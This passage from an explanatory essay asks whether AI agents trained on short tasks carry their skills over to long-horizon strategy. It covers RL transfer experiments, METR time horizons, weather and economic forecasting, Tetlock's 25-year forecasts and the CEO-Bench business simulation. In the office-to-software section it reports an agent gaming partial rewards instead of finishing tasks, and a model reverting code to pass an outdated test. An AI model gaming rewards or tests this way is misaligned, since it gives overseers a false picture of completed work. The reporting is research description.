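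The curriculum transferred weakly to chains longer than any in training, raising the success rate on chains of eight from 0% to 2.2%. It also helped with harder mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the average score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to about 3 of the 30 problems. A model trained on single problems scored 6.9%, though apparently after much less training. The score rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles but fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry.

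Motwani and colleagues also analysed how much a curriculum can save. In their model, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to

N · s_h,

where N is the number of attempts per update and s_h is the chance of getting a whole chain of h steps right. Suppose an untrained model gets each of 20 steps right half the time. It completes the chain about once in a million attempts, so training on the full chain would need an enormous N. A curriculum adds the 20th step only after the model has mastered the first 19, so most attempts get far enough to practise the new step. The necessary N then grows in proportion to the length of the chain instead of exponentially. Rewarding every correct step would give a similar saving.

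The proof assumes that each new step depends partly on its own parameters, that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, and that it starts with a reasonable chance of getting each new step right. It also needs a gradable task at every intermediate length. Motwani and colleagues could make chains of any length because every school problem has a known answer. Joining ten good one-year business plans doesn't necessarily produce a good ten-year plan, since the best ten-year plan may look bad after one year.

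They also found that a curriculum with fewer long chains and more short ones could work about as well, though it required more computing. This supports the reply from prediction and fits Christiano's view that an agent with good short-range skills may need only a modest number of long examples.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent with 106 billion parameters to reproduce machine learning papers, a task that takes hours. A language model judged the agent's code against a detailed list of criteria, and partial credit let the agent earn a reward even when it ran out of time. The agent first learned to imitate attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised its score on PaperBench from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by less, to 57.3 with a limit of two hours per attempt, then 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. The comparison doesn't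 show how much of this later gain came from the longer limits and how much from extra training. On other tests, reinforcement learning produced small gains, such as solving eight instead of seven of 48 hard terminal tasks.

### From coding tasks to multi-hour builds

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen tested whether training on coding tasks carries over to much larger ones. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and whose experts wrote the tasks, so the company would benefit commercially from a positive result.

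They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to change an existing program, and hidden tests checked the new behaviour. In the other 700, it had to produce some other result in a Linux terminal. The reward was the share of checks passed, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything covered by other tests, so the agent couldn't gain by breaking an old feature to add a new one.

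The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on six outside tests.

| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real programs) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (adding features) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

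SWE-Marathon is the most relevant test here. It gives agents up to ten hours to build complete systems, some of which experts estimate would take a person 400 hours. The training data contained nothing of that length or scope. The agent went from solving one of the 20 tasks to solving five, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3.2 to +42.3 percentage points (p = 0.089), so the improvement could be luck.

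The combined improvement across all the tests is very unlikely to come from chance in the test runs (p < 0.001, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one test because they share most of their tasks). But the researchers trained the model once and ran it once on each test, so nobody knows how much the results would differ with a second training run.

Mehta and colleagues also compared the agent's work before and after training on the same tasks. Before training, it often dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its code already handled, broke something that had to keep working, or checked its work against its own mistaken assumption. In one task with 20 requirements, it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it passed all 137. In a SWE-Marathon task, the trained agent had to write a decompressor but had no standard program to check it against. It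 first wrote a compressor so it could compress data and check that the decompressor recovered the original.

The agent seems to have learned mainly to finish its work. On DeepSWE, half of the original model's failed runs had passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. The agent's median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98 after training, whereas T1 took more turns after its training. Finishing more reliably could help a lot on long tasks, where one forgotten requirement can waste hours of work. But the examples can't show how often the new habits appear, because the researchers looked mainly at tasks that the agent solved only after training.

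The habits also depend on a precise specification. The agent could check its work because the task listed what the finished program had to do. A board that asks for a ten-year strategy can't provide such a list, and working out what belongs on it is a large part of developing the strategy.

### From office work to software

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports another Surge AI experiment, which tested transfer to a different domain. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and similar tools. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2, from 44.9% to 47.7%, and on three tests of general tool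 use.

The 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 extra tasks out of 731, which is probably too many to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. But the result again comes from a single training run, and the researchers give no confidence intervals.

Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another Moonshot model. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the two stages, so some of the improvement in software may come from what Kimi learned in its own training rather than from transfer from office work.

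The clearest change was that the agent ran a formal test in 73.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs, up from 37.5%, though the training had never explicitly rewarded testing. The agent's changes also became much smaller, averaging 112 added lines instead of 416. In one task, the agent had to change how a program handled certain characters, but an outdated test still checked for the old behaviour. The original model restored the old behaviour to pass the test, while the trained model identified the test as out of date. A strategist needs the same ability to pursue the main goal when a local measure conflicts with it.

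An early version gave rewards to partial attempts, and the agent learned to do well on the rewarded parts instead of finishing the task, like the robot that earned a bonus for reaching the doorway. The researchers replaced this with one reward for each complete attempt.

Even the final version partly rewarded activity. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making six tool calls, using several different tools and ending normally. This gave the agent something to learn from early on, when it almost never completed a task. But an attempt that met 10% of the criteria could earn the same 0.40 as one that met 35%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that these bonuses may partly explain why the agent became more willing to attempt and finish tasks.

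### When four steps don't teach sixteen

The outside tests in both Surge AI experiments differed from the training tasks in subject, difficulty and format as well as length. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) changed the length but kept the type of task the same. An agent had to produce a series of tables by taking 4, 8 or 16 actions, such as sorting or filtering rows. At each step, it saw all the tables so far and two proposed actions, one of which was right.

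Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to imitate the correct actions in four-action tasks. It then completed all 20 new tasks with four actions, five of 20 with eight, and none of 20 with 16. Another copy, trained on 16-action tasks, completed 17 of 20 tasks of that length, so the long tasks weren't beyond the model's ability.

Compounding errors can't explain the failure. Even when the researchers restored the correct tables before every choice, the agent trained on short tasks did no better than guessing after the fourth step of 16-action tasks, choosing correctly 50.4% of the time. Those later steps required the same kind of choice as the earlier ones, but with more tables in view.

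When the agent saw the contents of only the tables it needed for the next action, its accuracy on these choices rose to 98.3% and it completed 18 of 20 long tasks. Part of the gain came from revealing which tables mattered. When the researchers named the relevant tables but left all the contents visible, the agent completed seven of 20. Three models trained with the restricted view on 16-action tasks completed all 50 test tasks in that view, but none when every table was visible.

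This experiment used supervised training on one artificial type of task, and most of the evidence comes from very small models. A model with 27 billion parameters completed 16 of 20 long tasks with everything visible and no special training. Kimi K2.7 Code is far larger than that and practised on much more varied tasks, which may be why its skills carried over better. But the experiment shows that a model can perform perfectly on short tasks and still fail completely on longer ones. By year seven, a firm has accumulated many records that are irrelevant to the next decision, so an agent that copes only with the relevant ones needs someone to select them.

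Nie and colleagues also trained the larger model on ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks. When trained only on short tasks, it completed 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones, though the long tasks also covered different subjects. Adding longer tasks to the training raised its accuracy on single steps from 69.8% to 81.6% but lowered the number of attempts it completed from 46 to 27 out of 90, so single-step accuracy is an unreliable guide to whether an agent will finish a task.

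### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Even when training works, it may only make a model use abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on gradable problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

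The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with many. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts before training than after it. To see how this can happen, suppose a trained model always solves six of ten problems and never solves the other four. It scores 60% however many attempts it gets. If the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it scores 5% on average with one attempt but almost 100% with 128.

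The original models could reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not just by guessing. Yue and colleagues read one model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and sometimes reduces the range of problems it can solve. If so, practice on short tasks won't create a strategic skill that pretraining left out.

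On long tasks, however, concentrating an existing ability can greatly raise the success rate. An agent with 90% accuracy per step has about a 0.04% chance of completing the earlier 120-step plan even once in 128 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99%, it has a 30% chance of completing the plan in a single attempt. Training has in practice given the agent the ability to complete the task, even though it could already take every step.

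Yue and colleagues suggested that training agents over many turns might overcome the limit they had found, and later experiments support this. In *h1*, the model trained on the curriculum still outperformed the original on chains of six to eight problems when both had 128 attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the advantage of agents trained to use tools grew with the number of attempts. The training mainly improved how the agents used the information they retrieved, rather than what they searched for.

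*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage and looked for its source. The researchers had a trained agent and its original version choose actions from identical situations. The trained agent made the better choice only 46.8% of the time in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes. But when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it made the better choice 67.3% and 65.7% of the time. From these positions, it completed the coding task in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for the original.

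The training had therefore taught the agent to recover from mistakes more than to avoid them, so Zhu and colleagues are concerned about financial and database operations, where an agent can't always undo a mistake. When the agent had only a few turns, its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared. Varying the number of turns during training made the agent more reliable.

There is less agreement about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. Their models learned to handle more numbers and new structures, but remained weak on some deeply nested calculations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy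 on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it could already do each part separately. This is compatible with the premise that a strategist can combine its skills without much long-horizon feedback, provided it has seen some examples of skills being combined. Written records do contain examples of people combining skills over long periods. But the examples in the experiment were correct and complete, while records of corporate strategy are often inaccurate and incomplete.

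### METR's time horizon

All these experiments compare a model before and after a round of training. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead tracks the length of tasks that the leading models can complete. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve puts its chance of success at 50%. Task length is measured by how long an expert would take, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for 12 hours. The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, so it doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

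The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure is therefore the latest useful measurement, although stronger models have appeared since.

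The trend depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. But time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, and no plausible choice of tasks would eliminate that growth. Anyone who expected models trained mainly on short tasks to remain limited to them has to explain it.

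Developers may now be training on longer tasks, which could explain the growth in METR's series. They rarely publish the lengths of their training tasks, so we can't tell from the series how much of the growth is transfer from short tasks to long ones.

METR's results don't show much about open-ended work. Its tasks are mostly software tasks with results that a program can grade, and the agent usually works alone in an environment that changes only when the agent acts. But a company faces competitors who respond to what it does. Tests in which agents run a simulated business, such as CEO-Bench, are closer to open-ended work, but they also need a scoring rule.

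It is difficult to demonstrate transfer to tasks that nobody can grade, because reporting a success rate requires some way to recognise success. The closest available test is to grade the results but keep the grades out of training, as Surge AI did with software in the office experiment. This can show whether an agent does good work in a domain where it received no rewards, but not whether it does so when there is no right answer to check. In software there was a right answer, and the agent could run tests to look for it.

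## From short-range to long-range forecasting

Forecasting allows a more direct test of whether short-range skill extends to longer ranges, because anyone can grade a forecast once its date arrives. Weather is the easiest case because forecasters can check a ten-day forecast after ten days, the same physical laws apply every day, and the atmosphere doesn't react to published forecasts.

### Ten days of weather in six-hour steps

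*GraphCast* (2022) describes a learned weather model from Google DeepMind. The model takes the state of the world's weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then treats this prediction as the current state and predicts the following six hours. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on a single specialised chip. According to *ARROW* (2025), GraphCast is significantly faster and more accurate than traditional models, which calculate the weather from physical equations.

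Training runs GraphCast for several steps in a row and compares the predicted states with the recorded weather. As in DAgger, the model learns from states that its own errors have produced, but the correct answers come from the historical record instead of an expert.

Training on later steps can also teach a model to hedge. Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two cities, and each is equally likely. If training penalises squared error, the best single forecast is 20 mm for each city, which is certain to be wrong. Similarly, a strategist who plans for the average of two possible futures may be unprepared for either.

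Another way to limit compounding error is to take fewer steps. Pangu-Weather, another learned model, has separate networks for steps of different lengths, up to 24 hours. *ARROW* explains that Pangu-Weather always uses the longest step that fits in the remaining time, so it reaches ten days in ten steps instead of 40.

### How chaos limits a forecast

However good the model, it starts from imperfect measurements, and a chaotic system amplifies small errors. Suppose errors double every two days. An initial error of e₀ then grows after t days to

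e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/2).

An error of 100% means the forecast is no better than picking a random past day from the same season. The table compares two forecasters, one of whom starts with half the other's error.

| Days ahead | Error starting from 1% | Error starting from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% |
| 8 | 16% | 8% |
| 12 | 64% | 32% |
| 14 | 100% | 64% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

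Halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecasts, whatever the starting point. The forecaster who starts with a 1% error can make useful forecasts for about 13 days. To reach 30 days, she would need an initial error about 330 times smaller. Real errors don't grow at one fixed rate, but each extra day still requires a proportional reduction in measurement error, so steady gains in precision extend the forecast by less and less.

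Barak and Edelman reproduce a chart showing that weather forecasts have become much more accurate as technology has improved, but their accuracy still drops sharply at longer time horizons.

Some things about the distant future are predictable despite chaos. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 7 July 2036, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it. Similarly, a strategist may know how often recessions happen, and can plan for one without knowing its date.

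### Chained and direct forecasts of the economy

A forecaster who wants to predict unemployment two years ahead can chain 24 one-month forecasts, or fit a model that predicts the two-year figure in one step. Economists call these *iterated* and *direct* forecasts.

Suppose unemployment tends to return to its average, and a forecaster estimates that 90% of any gap from that average remains after a month. Chaining this estimate over 24 months predicts that 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, of the gap will remain after two years. If the true monthly figure is 95%, about 29% will remain, so a small error in the one-month model produces a large error in the two-year forecast. A direct forecast avoids this compounding by estimating the two-year relationship directly from the data. But 20 years of records contain 240 one-month changes and only ten separate two-year periods, so the direct estimate is much noisier.

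The theoretical literature mostly favoured direct forecasts, because simple one-month models are probably wrong and chaining them makes the errors worse. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, tested this on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They used simple linear models that predict each series from its own past values. Each forecast used only data from before the date a forecaster would have made it. They compared four chained and four direct methods, which differed in how many past months they used.

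| Months ahead | Series where a chained method was best (%) | Series where a direct method was best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 75 | 31 |
| 12 | 79 | 25 |
| 24 | 81 | 22 |

(The rows add up to more than 100% because of ties.)

Chained forecasts did better than direct ones, and their advantage grew with the horizon. One would expect the opposite if compounding error were the main problem. The differences were modest, though. At 24 months, the squared errors of direct forecasts were on average 5% to 10% larger than those of chained forecasts with past months selected in the same way.

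The exceptions were 35 series for prices, wages and money. When both methods used four months of history, direct forecasts of these series a year ahead had squared errors about 13% smaller than those of chained forecasts. This advantage disappeared when both used 12 months. Prices seem to depend on a long stretch of their own past, so a model given only four months is missing part of the state, and chaining repeats the resulting mistake at every step.

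Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. Chained forecasts do better when data are scarce and the horizon is long, while direct forecasts may do better when the one-step model has the wrong form. A firm planning for ten years has both problems, since it has very few ten-year records and its model of the market is surely wrong somewhere. Its best option is probably to chain short forecasts and include as much information as it can in the state.

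These results give only limited support to the reply from prediction. Chaining usually beats direct forecasting, but both could still be inaccurate. As the unemployment example shows, a chained forecast can also drift back towards the long-run average as the horizon grows. That is sensible when nothing better is available, but a strategist who already knows the average learns little from it.

### Records of forecasts about world events

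People usually forecast wars and elections by judgement, because these events lack long data series such as 240 monthly observations. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how accurate such forecasts are ten or more years ahead, and found that most old forecasts don't provide enough information to tell. Many are too vague to grade, such as one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually there was no simple method to compare their forecasts with. These problems also make past long-range forecasts less useful for training a machine.

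The best evidence comes from psychologist Philip Tetlock. In his *Expert Political Judgment* project, which began in the 1980s, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. People often cite the project as showing that expert forecasts decline towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found that accuracy did decline towards chance, but less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

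Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally good records, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. An online discussion of Muehlhauser's article, also titled *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, reproduces his account of the project's accuracy over time. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at giving the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

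One commenter in the discussion warns that the wording of the questions can distort such curves. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether an earthquake will happen within a year, and the chance is 50%. If the risk is constant and there has been no earthquake with a month to go, the chance is down to about 6%. The forecaster looks much more accurate near the end, even though she understands earthquakes no better than she did at the start.

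### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

Some of the forecasts Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 covered the next 25 years, and the last of these came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them. In both years, forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

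The score is the *Brier score*, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The "base rate" columns show what a forecaster would have scored by using the actual frequency of events in that period as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

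| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear experts still had real skill when forecasting 25 years ahead. On average, they gave countries that went nuclear a 72% chance of doing so and those that didn't a 9% chance, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. On borders, expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend heavily on the subject.

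Tetlock and colleagues also looked at how people extend a short forecast to a longer period. If the chance of an event in any five-year period is f, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years compounds to 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The forecasters' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition, but they usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate, which suggests that part of long-range skill is combining short-range judgements correctly. A computer program can do this calculation exactly if the risk is constant.

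This is still thin evidence. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only 15 nuclear experts took part across the two rounds, and only three of the candidates (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, so more careful work might have produced better results.

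Luck also affects the scores, because history runs only once. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others, although their judgement in 1997 would have been the same.

### Does near-term accuracy settle long-term disagreements?

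If fast feedback on short forecasts taught people to judge the distant future, the most accurate short-range forecasters should tend to agree about that future. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Some questions resolved within three years, and others run to 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the first 38 of 172 questions. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the forecasters' views on long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and the more pessimistic experts still disagreed after four months of exchanging arguments,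 which barely changed either group's views.

The tournament compared near-term accuracy with long-term beliefs that nobody can score yet, so it leaves open whether good short-range forecasters are also better at long-range forecasting. It does show that feedback over three years leaves a lot of room for disagreement about the rest of the century. If Yudkowsky is right that reality corrects false beliefs, we should expect forecasters to converge only where their beliefs imply different near-term predictions, and many beliefs about 2100 don't.

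On near-term questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules. The forecasters did badly on AI, where change was fast. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

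AI forecasters have much shorter track records than people do. In September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, which continually tests AI forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. By October 2026, it can't have scored any forecast made much more than two years ahead. Contests such as the Metaculus Cup run for a season, so their questions must resolve within months. A good score in either shows that a system can forecast near-term events, the skill the reply from prediction starts with, but doesn't show how far ahead that skill extends.

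Researchers could find out sooner by testing models on old questions, but most models were trained on text that describes the outcomes. A model trained only on text from before 1997 would avoid this problem. It could answer Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons, and researchers could score its 25-year forecasts the same day. Good forecasts would be strong evidence for the reply. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because the model would have less text to learn from than current models do.

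### The case for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman argue that greater ability helps less as the horizon grows. Sophisticated forecasters beat simple rules by a wide margin at shorter horizons, but beyond some point the system is so unpredictable that nobody can do better than the simple rules. They therefore expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at medium horizons and only a small advantage, if any, in long-term strategy.

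The weather example fits this pattern. The better forecaster's lead grows from half a percentage point at the start to 36 points on day 14, then disappears by day 16. Ability matters most just before the limit of predictability, so the argument depends on where that limit lies for the things a strategist needs to know. For nuclear weapons, that limit was apparently more than 25 years away. The experts' lead over other forecasters was larger at 10 and 25 years than at five, probably because few countries had changed nuclear status within five years, which left little to predict.

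Barak and Edelman also cite a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score in each job was above the average for all men.

| Job | Score above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
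| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading a company, chief executives would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies paying so much would keep passing over cleverer executives who would do better.

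The table is weak evidence about long horizons, because people enter these jobs in very different ways. Medical schools select for grades, which are closely related to test scores, while boards and voters also look for confidence, contacts and skill at managing people. Suppose a board picks the best of 1,000 candidates by adding up 16 equally important and unrelated qualities, one of which is the test score. The winner's total will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but their test score will typically be only about 0.8 above. That is close to the figure for heads of large companies, so the data are compatible with boards that value cognitive ability and choose perfectly.

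This calculation supports part of the argument, since it implies that cognitive ability is only one of many things a chief executive needs. But it doesn't show that additional ability stops helping. In the table, executives of larger firms have higher scores, which suggests that more ability keeps helping if larger firms have longer horizons. The scores also aren't evidence of what happens far outside the human range, or of how well any of these executives did their jobs.

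The appeal to high pay is also weaker if, as Barak and Edelman say elsewhere in the essay, people can rarely agree on whether a chief executive did well. Boards would then get very little feedback on whom to hire, and could easily go on undervaluing ability for decades.

### Strategy without distant forecasts

A better predictor may be a better strategist even if nobody can predict year ten, partly because a strategist only has to be less wrong than its rivals. Suppose two firms each make one important decision a month for ten years, and the first gets 55% right while the second gets 50%. The first firm has about a three-in-four chance of making more good decisions over the decade, even though neither firm forecasts more than a month ahead. If good decisions also bring in money to invest in the next ones, its lead could grow faster than this count suggests.

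Barak and Edelman could accept this, because they compare an AI strategist with humans who use short-term AI. Those humans could use the same monthly forecasts and get the same 55%. So the example supports the reply from prediction, by showing that short-range prediction can produce long-range success, but it doesn't show that the AI should be in charge.

A strategist can also profit from keeping its options open. Suppose two technologies are equally likely to become the standard in eight years, and a firm that is ready for the winner will earn £50 million. Committing to one now costs £10 million, for an expected profit of £15 million. The firm could instead spend £4 million on a small stake in each technology, then another £12 million on the winner once it is clear, for a guaranteed profit of £30 million. This doubles its expected profit without improving its forecast. But the firm has to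 know that these are the two candidates, and recognise the winner early enough to build.

Finally, a strategist can make the future more predictable by acting on it. A thermostat lets someone predict their living room's temperature a month from now to within a degree, which nobody can do for the temperature outdoors. A firm that signs a ten-year supply contract knows roughly what it will pay in year eight. Some of the nuclear experts' success may have come from this kind of control. One of them explained a 1997 forecast by noting that several Middle Eastern states had the means to build a bomb, but that Israel and the United States were watching and would make it difficult. Those programmes were easier to predict because powerful countries were working to prevent a bomb.

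Control of this kind depends on power as well as foresight, so it helps a large firm more than a small one. It also works less well when others are trying to control the same thing. A firm may be able to fix its supply costs for a decade, but if it and its main rival each plan to hold 60% of the market in year ten, at least one will fall short.

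## How AI agents do at running simulated businesses

Forecasts help a strategist only if they lead to good decisions. Several tests from 2026 measure how good those decisions are by having an AI agent run a simulated company, so researchers can see within hours or days how a year's strategy turned out. The researchers don't train the models on the simulators first, so a good result has to come from skills the models learned elsewhere, presumably mostly from text and much shorter tasks.

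### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. This is probably the closest test so far to corporate strategy. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can search a database of 19 tables.

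The agent's customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a private budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price, which the agent has to infer from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. The agent pays most costs immediately but waits for the results. Customers pay monthly, research takes days or weeks, and a poor product leads to cancellations at the next bill and then to a worse reputation. A competitor also keeps raising the quality that customers expect, partly by copying the agent's improvements.

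Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows the best run for some of them.

| Player | Final cash, best run ($ million) | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 15.76 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.63 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.31 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.40 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.37 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 |

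Only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and each also went bankrupt at least once. They still did far better than the models they replaced. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million partway through the simulation but never finished with more than $33,000.

No model matched the very simple rule-based program, which keeps its prices fixed, spends heavily on one group of customers and buys computing capacity according to recent use. It never negotiates, researches the market or reads complaints. The comparison favours the program, though, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it over the full 500 days, with the same random seed the agents faced, and reported the best. The program also chose its advertising channel from the simulator's own table of what works, which the agents had to infer from sales data.

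The result still suggests that long-horizon feedback helps. A crude strategy selected through 24 complete trials beat much more sophisticated agents that had no practice runs. A real company would need about 33 years to run those trials one after another.

### Did better forecasters run better companies?

Every simulated week, the agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues measured the percentage error of five models' forecasts, averaged over the first four weeks. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run.

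We would expect this if the reply from prediction were right, but it is weak evidence. The five models come from the top and bottom of the ranking, so almost any measure of general ability would separate them. Chen and colleagues also found that the two better models used the word "if" more often in their notes.

The measure also reflects control as well as prediction. An agent's future cash depends on what it decides to spend, so an agent that sticks to its plans can forecast its cash more easily. Percentage error also penalises companies that are already in trouble, because missing by $50,000 is a 5% error for a company that ends up with $1 million but a 50% error for one that ends up with $100,000. A better test would be to give a weak agent more accurate forecasts and see whether it made better decisions.

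The agent couldn't judge from a cash forecast alone, even a perfect one, whether an investment was worth making. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 because the agent was investing in the product and advertising.

Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, in which no model they tested finished with more cash than it started with. They conclude that current models are weak even at pursuing a short-term goal. But the low point in Claude Fable 5's best run suggests that 50 days may also be too short to earn back an investment.

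### An online shop with early and late signals

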